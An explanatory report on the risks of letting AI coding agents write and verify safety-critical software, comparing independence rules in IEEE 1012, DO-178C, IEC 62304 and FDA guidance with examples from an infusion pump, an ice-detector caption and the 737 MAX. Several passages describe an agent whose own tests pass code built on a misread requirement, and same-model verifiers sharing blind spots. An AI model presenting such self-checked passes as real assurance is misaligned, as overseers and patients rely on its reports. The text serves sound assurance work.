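# Risks of automating verification and testing for safety-critical and defense software

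## What software verification is for

Software verification means checking that a program meets its written requirements. Regulators and buyers of software for aircraft, medical devices and weapons want evidence of this checking before they accept a program, and part of their confidence comes from knowing that someone other than the developer did it. AI systems can now write a program, write its tests and decide what results count as passing. Following one small device from first idea to release shows what that changes. The example used here is an infusion pump that gives a hospital patient a dose of painkiller at the press of a button.

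### From need to release

The pump must give the patient relief without giving an overdose. Engineers turn that need into a requirement, a sentence exact enough to build from: "The pump shall deliver no more than 10 mg in any one-hour period." A programmer writes code to meet the requirement, and testers run the code and compare its behavior with the requirement. Finally, an authorized person reviews the test results and releases the pump for use.

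Mistakes can enter at every step, and engineers look for them through verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines verification as answering the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as answering "Are we building the right product?" If the pump delivers 12 mg in an hour, it violates its 10 mg requirement, and verification should catch the error. If 10 mg is already too much for a small child, the pump can meet its requirement and still do harm. Only validation can catch that, because it compares the requirement with what users and the real environment need. Verification and validation fail for different reasons, although engineers often combine them in practice.

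Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write the whole chain in two lines of logic. Let R be the need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the device will work, and P the program. The development is correct if

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

where ⊨ means "guarantees". The program must guarantee the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions must guarantee the need. For the pump, W includes the assumption that the nurse has entered the right drug concentration. If the bag holds a solution twice as strong as the number on the screen, P still satisfies S and the patient gets double the dose. No amount of testing against S will reveal this, because the error lies in W.

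### The two parts of a test

A test needs an input and a way to judge the output. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. One part of the test calls the function with two numbers, and the other part, the test oracle, checks the returned value. For the pump, the input might be two button presses for 10 mg each, at 1:50 and 2:05. The oracle would check that the second press delivers nothing, since only fifteen minutes have passed.

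*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. Howden later described an oracle as "an external mechanism" for checking a program's output, in a passage that the testing site DevelopSense reproduces. His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results. The word "external" matters because an expected result copied from the program's own output can't show whether that output is correct.

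In *The Art of Software Testing*, a standard textbook, Myers (2012) says every test needs an oracle, a definition of the expected output, which testers should write down before running the test. Otherwise, they tend to accept a plausible but wrong output as correct because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

For decades, the oracle, which determines whether a program's output is correct, was the part of testing that resisted automation. Barr and colleagues count nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs, with many advances, but none settled how to check the resulting outputs. A few projects have a formal specification that a machine can consult, but in most, a person has to work out the right answer. Language models will write an expected result for any input, but that result can be wrong even if the test compiles and runs. Chu and colleagues attribute incorrect expectations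 to causes including missing context, ambiguous specifications and the limits of the models, and list the correctness of oracles as an open challenge.

### What a pass means

A test compares what the code did with the result the oracle specifies. A pass means that the two agree, but both could be wrong, because neither is checked against anything known to be correct. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that it can be known only in the most trivial cases.

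Suppose the pump's programmer misreads "any one-hour period" as each hour on the clock, so the code resets its running total at 2:00. If the patient presses the button at 1:50 and again at 2:05, the pump gives 10 mg each time, which is twice the limit in 15 minutes. Whether the test catches this error depends on who wrote the oracle and how they interpreted the limit.

| Code | Oracle | Result of the test | Consequence |
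|---|---|---|---|
| Right: refuses the second press | Right: expects a refusal | Pass | The pass is deserved |
| Wrong: delivers the second dose | Right: expects a refusal | Fail | The team finds the fault |
| Right: refuses the second press | Wrong: expects a second dose | Fail | False alarm; someone may "repair" correct code |
| Wrong: delivers the second dose | Wrong: expects a second dose | Pass | The fault goes out with the pump |

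The last row is the dangerous one, and it occurs only when both people make the same mistake. The test then passes, and the result looks exactly like the deserved pass in the first row. Different mistakes still produce a useful disagreement. If the tester had wrongly expected a half dose at 2:05, for example, the test would have failed, and somebody would have gone back to read the requirement.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give the logic behind the table. Take a test t, a program p and the true specification s, by which they mean what the software really ought to do, whatever the requirements document contains. An oracle is complete if correct behavior always passes, and completeness rules out the false alarm. An oracle is sound if a pass always implies correct behavior:

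o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s)

Here o(t, p) means that the oracle passes the program on that test, and corr(t, p, s) means that the program's behavior on that test is correct. Soundness rules out the last row. Most people who read a green test report assume soundness without noticing, yet Staats and colleagues observe that oracles in practice "are rarely sound". Their usual example is an oracle that checks only some of the outputs. A pump test that checks for the message "limit reached" on the screen but not whether the motor has stopped will pass a pump that shows the message and keeps pumping.

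Even with a sound oracle, testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The correct code and the faulty code would both refuse presses at 1:10 and 1:25, so a test using those times would never trigger the fault. Exhaustive testing is impractical. Myers calculates that testing every path through a small program with about 100 trillion possible paths would take about a billion years at five minutes per path.

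### Why developers are poor judges of their own work

Myers advises programmers not to test their own programs if they can avoid it, for two reasons. First, people who have just built something do not really want to find it broken, and they know so well what the code should do that they may not notice when it does something else. Second, a programmer who has misunderstood the requirement will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. The pump's programmer, thinking in clock hours, would write a test that expects the press at 2:05 to deliver a dose.

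Experiments support the psychological reason, at least for the choice of tests. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an original experiment with three replications in which people designed tests from a specification. Participants wrote significantly more tests that followed the specification than tests that probed what it left out. (For the pump, a test of the second kind might check the hourly total on the night the clocks go back.) Time pressure strengthened this tendency in the combined results, although results differed between sites and the researchers could not explain why. The experiments measured which tests people design, not how many faults they miss. However, a review of the wider research, *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), connects confirmation bias in testing with more defects in finished products.

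*A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* offers preliminary evidence that a version of ChatGPT shares human testers' bias toward tests that confirm the code works. The more serious worry is that the code and its tests can share a misunderstanding even without this bias. When the code and the test oracle both come from one reading of the requirement, any error in that reading carries into both.

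### Three kinds of independence

The traditional remedy is to have somebody other than the developer check the software. In the strong form, called independent verification and validation (IV&V), a separate organization does this work. The engineering association IEEE published the current edition of the reference standard for IV&V, IEEE 1012, in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An annex to the 2004 edition divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005), and NASA still explains its own IV&V in the same terms.

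Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. For the pump, a second engineer reads "any one-hour period" without having seen the code or discussed it with the programmer. If that engineer reads it as any sixty minutes, the test at 2:05 fails and reveals the fault. Under the annex, the checkers should also have their own tools. Where a tool such as a compiler is too expensive to duplicate, they should test the shared one for errors that could hide errors in the product.

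Managerial independence puts the checkers under a different chain of command from the developers. The checkers choose which parts of the software to examine, by what methods and on what schedule, and they report their findings without first getting the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so a late project cannot cut testing to pay for more programming. Both protect the checkers' freedom to examine awkward parts of the software and report bad news, but neither makes them better at spotting a misread requirement.

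Verification arrangements vary in how much of this protection they offer. In the early 1990s a committee examined the Space Shuttle's software and described the range in the National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. "Classical" IV&V, at one end, has all three kinds of independence; the committee's example was the Navy's Trident submarine program, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. An "embedded" team, at the other end, works beside the developers, uses their checklists and answers to the same managers. The committee warned that such a team can approve the group's mistakes without realizing it. According to the IEEE annex, checkers from the developer's own company may also overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers.

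Separating checkers from developers has drawbacks. The Air Force told the same committee that findings took longer to arrive the further its checkers were from the developers. In a note in the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a lecturer questions whether an objective outsider will have an accurate idea of what the customer wants. NASA nevertheless defends the practice in its software handbook, citing its experience with the Shuttle and the International Space Station. Problems surfaced well into operations although the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and new people with new tools found more. Safety rules generally call for more independence as the possible harm grows, and DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, follows this pattern.

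### When one agent does every step

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text, including code, and that writes new text or code in response to a request. A coding agent is a language model that can also edit files, run programs and repeat its attempts until a task is done. Sion and April describe how such an agent typically works. It reads the specification, chooses an interpretation, and writes the code and then the tests, including the expected results. It runs the tests, diagnoses any failures, changes the code and runs the tests again. When all the tests pass, it reports that the work is ready.

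An agent that interprets the pump's requirement in clock hours will write a counter that resets at 2:00 and a test that expects a second dose at 2:05. The test passes the first time, without any cheating or shortcuts. Sion and April call this "Consistency Is Not Correctness": the code and the tests match each other, but neither matches the specification. A human programmer who tested alone could make the same mistake. In a traditional project, though, a second person would normally check the work against their own reading of the requirement, and the agent can now take over that job too. People are also less likely to notice the mistake, because agents write code faster than anyone can review it line by line. Sion and April therefore expect human control to shift from the code to the evidence about the code, which makes the quality of that evidence more important.

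None of this shows that agents often misread requirements. Sion and April had an agent build three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and its programs were correct in all 15 runs. They did find a milder problem, which was that the agent's tests left some of the programs' correct behavior unchecked, so a later change could have broken that behavior without any test failing. They suggest that a strong model and careful specifications may have prevented worse failures, and they cite studies of larger tasks that did find them.

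They also translate the three kinds of independence for agents. Technical independence means that the verifier has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or code, and it may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, so nothing should reward the verifier for a passing result. The translation is sensible, but it leaves a gap in technical independence. Two copies of one model share their training, unlike two human engineers, who bring different educations and habits of reading to the requirement. A fresh conversation may therefore not provide the fresh viewpoint that IEEE had in mind.

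When one system produces both the code and the test oracle, a passing result proves only that the two agree on the inputs tried. Any further conclusion depends on how likely they were to be wrong in the same way.

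## How avionics rules separate writing code from checking it

Civil aviation restricts who may check which work, to help prevent one person's misreading from ending up in both the code and the tests. The rules are in DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the US standards organization RTCA published in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

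DO-178C is guidance, so a manufacturer can in principle take another route to approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. Its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which is still listed as active, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company that chooses this way must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also accepts DO-178C, and allows another method if it gives an equivalent level of safety and the agency approves it.

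DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the methods fairly open. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructed the reasoning behind the document for the FAA, treats the activities in DO-178C as suggestions, because a company may propose others. The committee that wrote DO-178C was also told to keep the objectives independent of any particular technology, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012). A company that wants to use AI therefore has to argue that its evidence meets objectives written with human engineers in mind.

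### Grading software by the harm it could do

Before programming starts, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft identifies the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets Level A. Level B is for hazardous failures, Level C for major ones and Level D for minor ones. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

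DO-178C takes this grade as given. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the assessors mistakenly grade Level A software as Level D, a team that follows the guidance perfectly will still do much less checking and will probably miss more critical errors.

### From a system requirement to tested code

The designers of a hypothetical airplane with two ice detectors want the crew to know when the detectors disagree in flight. This is the system requirement. The software team turns it into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do: "The software shall light the ICE DISAGREE caption while exactly one detector reports ice and the airplane is in flight." The team then designs the program's components and writes low-level requirements for each, with enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. In this example, a low-level requirement would specify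 the three input signals, the output, and how often the program must update it.

The team also records which item came from which, a practice called traceability. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains why the links must run both ways. Tracing from requirements to code shows that every requirement led to some code, and tracing back shows that every piece of code serves a requirement. The second check is needed because aviation regulations allow airborne software to do only what its designers intended. Some low-level requirements, such as a rule about the order in which tasks run, don't come from a higher-level requirement. The software team reports these "derived" requirements to the safety assessors, who decide whether they create a new hazard.

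Government reviewers rely heavily on the links between requirements, design, code and test results. They cannot read everything, so they take samples. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) gave the example of following one chain of links from the system requirements to the test results. But a link only records that somebody connected two items. If the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement meant "exactly one", the link looks the same as it would for correct code.

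Reviewers are supposed to catch this by comparing each item with the one above it: high-level requirements with system requirements, low-level requirements with high-level ones, and code with low-level requirements. Level D requires only the first comparison, because the objectives for low-level requirements and source code apply only at Level C and above.

The team also writes requirements-based tests, whose inputs and expected results come from the requirements. Some use normal inputs, while robustness tests check how the program handles abnormal ones, such as a lost detector signal. Salman and colleagues found in their experiments that people tend to neglect robustness tests, so DO-178C helps by making them an objective at every level from D upward. Testers run at least some of the tests on the computer used in the aircraft, because certain errors appear only there.

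Rapita Systems estimates that writing the code takes 5% or less of the total effort in most projects and says that verification takes far more. The company has an interest in stressing the cost of verification, but if the estimate is even roughly right, an AI that only wrote the code would save an avionics company very little. The large savings are in requirements, reviews and tests, so a company adopting AI to cut costs has a strong reason to automate the checks too.

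### Why requirements come first and coverage second

After running the requirements-based tests, the team measures structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests executed. The order matters because code that the tests never ran suggests a problem, which the team must then identify. A requirement may have no test, or the programmer may have added a sensible feature missing from the requirements or left behind a fragment of an abandoned design. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, a Mobility Engineering article by two employees of the tool company LDRA, mentions such fragments as one source of "dead" code, which no input can reach.

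Depending on the cause, the right response is to add a test, correct a requirement or remove the code. A tester who looked at the unexecuted line and wrote an input to reach it would raise the coverage figure but hide the problem that the gap in coverage had revealed. Rapita Systems recommends such tests to programmers as an early warning that some code may be hard to cover, but says they can't count as evidence of compliance.

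Practitioners disagree about how strictly to apply the rules on test coverage. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes companies that start measuring coverage while the system is still starting up, so half the code may count as covered before any test has begun. Romanski thinks certification reviewers should reject this practice. At Level A, his company counts only the coverage from tests of low-level requirements, because those requirements describe what each piece of code should do and which values to try.

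The required coverage depends on the software level. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, in which the tests make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

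The ice detectors show how MC/DC works. Let A mean that the left detector reports ice, B that the right one does, and C that the airplane is in flight. The programmer has misread the requirement and written

(A or B) and C

when the requirement was "exactly one of A and B, and C". In the table, TFT means that A is true, B is false and C is true.

| Input (A, B, C) | Caption according to the code | Caption according to the requirement |
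|---|---|---|
| TFT | On | On |
| FFT | Off | Off |
| FTT | On | On |
| TFF | Off | Off |
| TTT | On | **Off** |

The first four inputs give full MC/DC. TFT and FFT differ only in A and produce different captions, so A alone can change the result. FTT and FFT show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C. The code gives the right answer for all four inputs. It is wrong only when both detectors report ice in flight, because it then tells the crew that the detectors disagree.

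A can affect the outcome only when B is false and C is true, so any set of tests with full MC/DC must contain TFT and FFT. By the same reasoning for B, it must contain FTT. It also needs at least one input in which C is false. These requirements take up all four tests in a minimum set, so a team that stops at the minimum never tries TTT, whichever set it chooses.

A tester who starts from the requirement would probably try TTT early, because "exactly one" raises the question of what happens with both. The caption should stay dark, but the code lights it, so the test fails. Catching the fault takes both the right input and an expected result drawn from the requirement. If the tester added TTT but copied the expected result from the code, the test would trigger the fault and still pass. Coverage tools record only what ran, so an AI that writes its tests from the code, including the expected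 results, can reach full coverage without detecting any faults.

MC/DC is still worth having because it is good at exposing conditions that the tests never exercised, although it can't show whether the code does what the requirement meant. NASA, which wants full MC/DC for its safety-critical software, describes it as a compromise between decision coverage and testing every combination of conditions. Testing every combination would take only 8 tests for the ice caption but 1,024 for a decision with ten independent conditions, where MC/DC can take as few as 11.

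### Which checks need a second person

DO-178C requires independence for some of its objectives. The totals below match Rapita Systems' handbook, and the independence figures are the ones people in the field usually give.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, verification | Needing independence | Of these, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 43 | 30 | 25 |
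| B | Hazardous | 69 | 41 | 18 | 13 |
| C | Major | 62 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A web page from Rapita Systems gives independence figures of 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three higher at each level than the figures above. DO-178C has three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, which apply equally at all four levels, so the page's figures may include them. Holloway and Graydon support the lower figure for Level B. They list 13 verification objectives that need independence at that level, and five more for quality assurance bring the total to 18.

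The 13 at Level B cover most of the path from requirements to tests:

- High-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and use accurate algorithms (three objectives).
- Low-level requirements pass the same three checks against the high-level requirements.
- The source code complies with the low-level requirements.
- Separate data files that configure the software are correct, and somebody has verified them (two objectives).
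- The finished program complies with the low-level requirements, which is where low-level testing comes in.
- The tests achieve statement coverage, decision coverage and coverage of the connections between components (three objectives).

Level A requires independence for another 12 objectives. Three concern the software's architecture, including the barriers that stop one part of the program from disturbing another. Two cover whether the source code follows that architecture and is accurate and consistent, and one covers robustness against the low-level requirements. The remaining six concern the testing itself: whether the test procedures are correct, whether the results are correct, whether the tests cover the high-level requirements, whether they cover the low-level ones, whether they achieve MC/DC, and whether somebody has verified any code that the compiler added. DO-178C therefore does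 not require a second person to check the test procedures or results at Level B.

At Levels C and D, the only objectives that require independence concern quality assurance. Quality assurance staff need enough authority that engineering managers can't overrule them. They audit whether the team followed its own plans and standards, but they do not repeat the technical checks, so a programmer at Level C may review and test their own code.

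Moving from Level C to Level A adds nine objectives but raises the number that require independence from 5 to 30. Moving from B to A adds two objectives and 12 independence requirements. Much of the extra assurance at the top levels therefore comes from having someone else do checks that the lower levels already include. If one AI system both writes and checks the code, Level A and B projects could lose the most of that assurance.

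### What DO-178C means by independence

RTCA defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that makes objective evaluation possible. For verification, this means that someone other than the item's developer checks it. Section 6.2 of DO-178C allows the use of a tool "to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity", so a tool may take the place of the second person. Under the same section, the person who writes a set of low-level tests should not be the person who wrote the code from the same requirements.

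The rule applies to each item separately. Two programmers can write one component each and test each other's, and both are independent for the component they test, even if they share an office and a manager. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* summarizes DO-248C, the official companion that explains DO-178C, and notes that a different company or reporting structure is unnecessary. This requires much less than the three kinds of independence in IEEE's standard. It is roughly technical independence, except that the checkers can also work on development.

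As an exception, the author of the code may also write the tests for the high-level requirements. According to LDRA's account of DO-248C, this is because teams develop high-level requirements more collaboratively. Presumably several people have discussed what a requirement means before one of them writes the test.

DO-248C also gives the purpose of independence, which is to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. For many objectives, however, Holloway and Graydon found that neither document explains why meeting them is enough. The committee's members mostly agreed that the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. This makes it hard to judge substitutes for many of the traditional checks. Because independence has a stated purpose, reviewers can compare a proposed arrangement with that purpose as well as with the rule's wording.

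### Would two sessions of one AI model count?

Suppose one session of a language model writes the ice-caption code from its low-level requirement, and another session of the same model writes the tests without access to the code or the earlier conversation.

DO-178C refers to persons, so whether the tests are independent of the code depends on who counts as the developer. The most natural answer is the engineer who runs the session and takes responsibility for its output. An engineer who runs one session for the code and another for the tests is therefore the author of both, which fails the independence requirement. If a colleague runs the second session, the requirement is met, even if both engineers type almost the same request and accept whatever comes back. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a paper from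 a user group for these standards, likewise interprets a similar rule about software tools to mean that, for the tools that need the most scrutiny, the people who write the test cases should not be the people who developed the tool.

A company could instead present the second session as a tool that does the equivalent of a human check, but it would then need evidence that the tool is reliable enough, under a companion document called DO-330. LDRA argues that qualified tools can provide independence without separate staff. That is reasonable for the products LDRA sells and mentions, such as analyzers that apply fixed rules to code. But writing a test from an English sentence requires a judgment about what the sentence means, and independence is supposed to ensure that this judgment is made twice.

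The purpose of the rule is harder to satisfy, because the two sessions share their training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that even two organizations that are technically, managerially and financially independent could license the same model, and so "satisfy the standard and share the blind spots". It concludes that engineers should measure independence for the particular pair of systems rather than infer it from an organization chart. Sion and April likewise observe that IV&V and its standards did not anticipate a verifier that may fail in the same ways as the builder. Neither argument establishes how often such shared failures occur, which is an empirical question.

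Two points weigh against this concern. DO-178C has never required anyone to measure how differently two human engineers think, and two colleagues with the same education and employer may share many habits. Low-level requirements also leave little to interpret. Given the requirement "exactly one of left and right", a capable model will probably interpret it correctly in both sessions.

This second point mostly moves the problem up to the low-level requirements, though. If an AI also wrote the low-level requirement and put "either detector" where the high-level requirement specified "exactly one", both later sessions could follow it faithfully, and the code and tests would agree. DO-178C has two remaining checks that could catch the error. One is the review of low-level requirements against high-level ones, which must be independent at Levels A and B. The other is testing against the high-level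 requirements, using tests that the code's author may write. If the same model performs that review and writes those tests, one misreading can go undetected.

Avionics companies have already faced a milder version of this problem in model-based development, where engineers draw a detailed design model, software generates code from it, and the same tools often do much of the verification. LDRA warns that the generated code can match the model even when the model differs from the real world, and recommends extra verification against the requirements. The problem is milder in this case because a design model is fixed and open to inspection, while a language model's interpretation of a sentence is usually neither.

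Two sessions of one AI model can therefore satisfy the wording of DO-178C if a different engineer takes responsibility for each, but satisfying its purpose requires evidence that the sessions don't tend to misread the same things.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

All these safeguards compare one item with another, and the chain of comparisons ends at the system requirements, which come from outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that if those requirements overlook a hazard, a team that follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements.

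The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the airplane handle acceptably at a high angle of attack, when the nose points too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

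MCAS took its reading from only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air flight, according to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the airplane were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. Five seconds after the pilots corrected the stabilizer, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

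The Indonesian investigators found that relying on a single sensor had met all certification requirements. Boeing had justified the design with assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, which followed the industry's guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined these assumptions in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognize the stabilizer's movement and counter it. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not a faulty sensor, which on the accident flights also set off several warnings at once.

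An independent tester who had the MCAS requirements but had not seen the code would feed in a high angle of attack from the selected sensor and expect a nose-down command. The software would give one, and the test would pass. A second tester from another company would have written much the same test, and full MC/DC would not have shown whether the sensor reading was correct. In Sion and April's terms, the program satisfied its specification, but the assumptions about the world were false. Finding that out was a task for validation and the safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

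The 737 MAX also had the kind of fault that verification should catch. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the display software enabled it only on airplanes with an optional indicator. The alert therefore did not work on the Lion Air airplane, which lacked the indicator. The software failed to meet its requirement, and testing it against that requirement on an airplane without the indicator would have revealed the fault. The Indonesian report lists the missing alert as a contributing factor because a working alert could have helped maintenance staff identify the bad sensor.

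Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed what MCAS had to do. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. Checking the old code against the old requirements would not have led to these changes.

Holloway and Graydon warn against adopting DO-178C alone in other industries where software developers usually write their own requirements, because the standard depends on someone else having written them well. A project is in the same position when a coding agent receives a short description and writes its own detailed requirements.

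## Who checks medical-device software

Medical-device rules give a manufacturer much more freedom than DO-178C does to decide who tests the code. The infusion pump's maker needs a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and producing its devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the requirements for that system. Most manufacturers also follow an international standard for the software.

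### What IEC 62304 requires

The standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2006), usually called IEC 62304, sorts software by the harm it could do. According to MathWorks, which sells engineering software, Class A software cannot injure anyone, Class B could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C could cause death or serious injury. The pump's dose limit would normally be Class C. A 2015 amendment lets the manufacturer consider protection outside the software, so a mechanical valve that prevented an overdose could justify a lower class.

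The class determines which steps the manufacturer must carry out. The table includes a change from the 2015 amendment, which extended system testing to Class A.

| Step | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Verification of each unit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integration testing | No | Yes | Yes |
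| Testing the whole software system against its requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before verifying a unit, the smallest separately tested piece of the program, the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for it. For Class C software, these criteria must also cover a list of common problem areas where they apply, including the order of events, the flow of data, memory overflows and values at the edge of a permitted range. The standard does not require any particular level of structural coverage, so it has no equivalent to MC/DC.

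It also has no equivalent of DO-178C's rule on independence. Test records must identify the tester, but the tester may be the programmer, even for Class C software. The same person, or the same AI system, could therefore write both the pump's hourly counter and its tests without breaking the standard.

Some separation comes later, when the manufacturer validates the complete product. IEC 62304 leaves that step to other standards, and BSI, the British standards body, shows the same division in the draft of the next edition. One of these, IEC 60601-1 for electrical medical equipment, requires the person leading validation of a programmable system to be independent of the design team. That person might still catch the pump's clock-hour error.

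A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace the three classes with two levels, the upper of which would cover the current Classes B and C. The new edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, thinks it may not be published until 2029.

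### The FDA's advice on independence

The FDA goes further than IEC 62304, but only as a recommendation. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which still applies to software inside devices, calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and favors an independent evaluation whenever possible, especially for higher-risk uses. A company can hire an outside organization or assign employees who had no part in the design but know enough to judge it. The FDA says smaller firms may need to be creative in keeping reviews independent.

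Its principles for testing are more specific. Testers should use the specification to define the expected result in advance. Testing should have "independence from coding", and testers should use different tools from coders. The advice about tools long predates language models, but it fits them well. A manufacturer that uses one model to write both the pump's code and its tests does not follow that advice, even if a different engineer runs each session. DO-178C's wording would allow this arrangement.

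The same document reports that the FDA analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, someone introduced the defect by changing the software after its initial production and distribution. These figures are old, but they show why the FDA wants manufacturers to recheck the rest of a program after even a small change. Coding agents make software easier to change, so a company that uses them may have to do this rechecking much more often.

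### What changed in the quality-system rule

Until February 2026, US law contained one firm requirement for an outside view. Manufacturers had to hold formal design reviews to examine whether a design was adequate. Under the old regulation (FDA 2014), each review had to include somebody "who does not have direct responsibility for the design stage being reviewed".

The FDA has since replaced most of its own text with an international standard, ISO 13485, through *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which took effect on February 2, 2026. ISO 13485 requires a design review to include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, along with other specialists, but it does not explicitly require anyone from outside that stage. When commenters pointed this out, the FDA agreed and replied that the standard gives companies flexibility to balance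 their staffing with "the important contribution of independent review".

Tonya Wilbon, an FDA official, took the same position at a public meeting three weeks before the change and added that the agency expects people who can provide "meaningful oversight" of the design (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026).

The difference may be small in practice, because the FDA also expects design reviews to work much as they did before. The old rule required only one reviewer who was not responsible for the work, not a second set of tests. But the regulation no longer explicitly forbids a company that wants to save money from staffing the review of AI-written pump software entirely with engineers responsible for it.

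The new rule also strengthens oversight by letting FDA inspectors ask for a company's internal audit reports, which the old regulation exempted. If an audit found that nobody independent had examined the pump's tests, an inspector could read that finding.

### Software that makes or tests a device

Device makers also use a great deal of software that never reaches a patient, such as the program that controls a filling machine or the database that tracks complaints. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers this kind of software. The FDA issued it on February 3, 2026, to replace a version from September 2025. It does not cover the design verification of software inside a device, but it lists artificial intelligence among the tools its method can apply to.

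In this method, the manufacturer first identifies what it will use the software for, then considers how each function could foreseeably fail and what would follow. If a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function has a "high process risk", and the manufacturer should match its checks to the harm the device could do. Lighter checks are enough for other functions and can include unscripted testing, in which testers work without step-by-step instructions.

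If the pump's manufacturer bought an AI test generator and used it on the filling machine's control software, the guidance would clearly apply. The FDA treats tools that automate the testing of production software as supporting software, which often carries less risk. In one of its examples, a tool turns a user's on-screen actions into test scripts for a production system. The FDA considers the risk low because a failure would delay updates but should not endanger anyone.

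The rules are less settled when the manufacturer uses the generator on the pump's own software. The tests it writes are part of the pump's design verification, so the 2002 principles apply to them. Under those principles, test tools should be at least as good as the product they help develop, with documented evidence that they work for their intended use. For the details, the 2002 document refers to its section 6, which the 2026 guidance has replaced. This probably means that the manufacturer should use the newer method to decide how much evidence the generator needs. RAPS's *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency left some concerns about validating certain tools unaddressed.

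The generator's risk depends largely on whether anyone checks its output. The FDA gives the example of a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The system poses an intermediate risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but a high risk if it does that check itself, even though the rest of its work is the same. By this logic, a generator is not high-risk if an engineer compares every test with the pump's requirements and reliably finds the bad ones. It is high-risk if the generated tests alone determine whether the pump's software is acceptable, and the evidence that the generator works should then be proportionate to the danger of an overdose.

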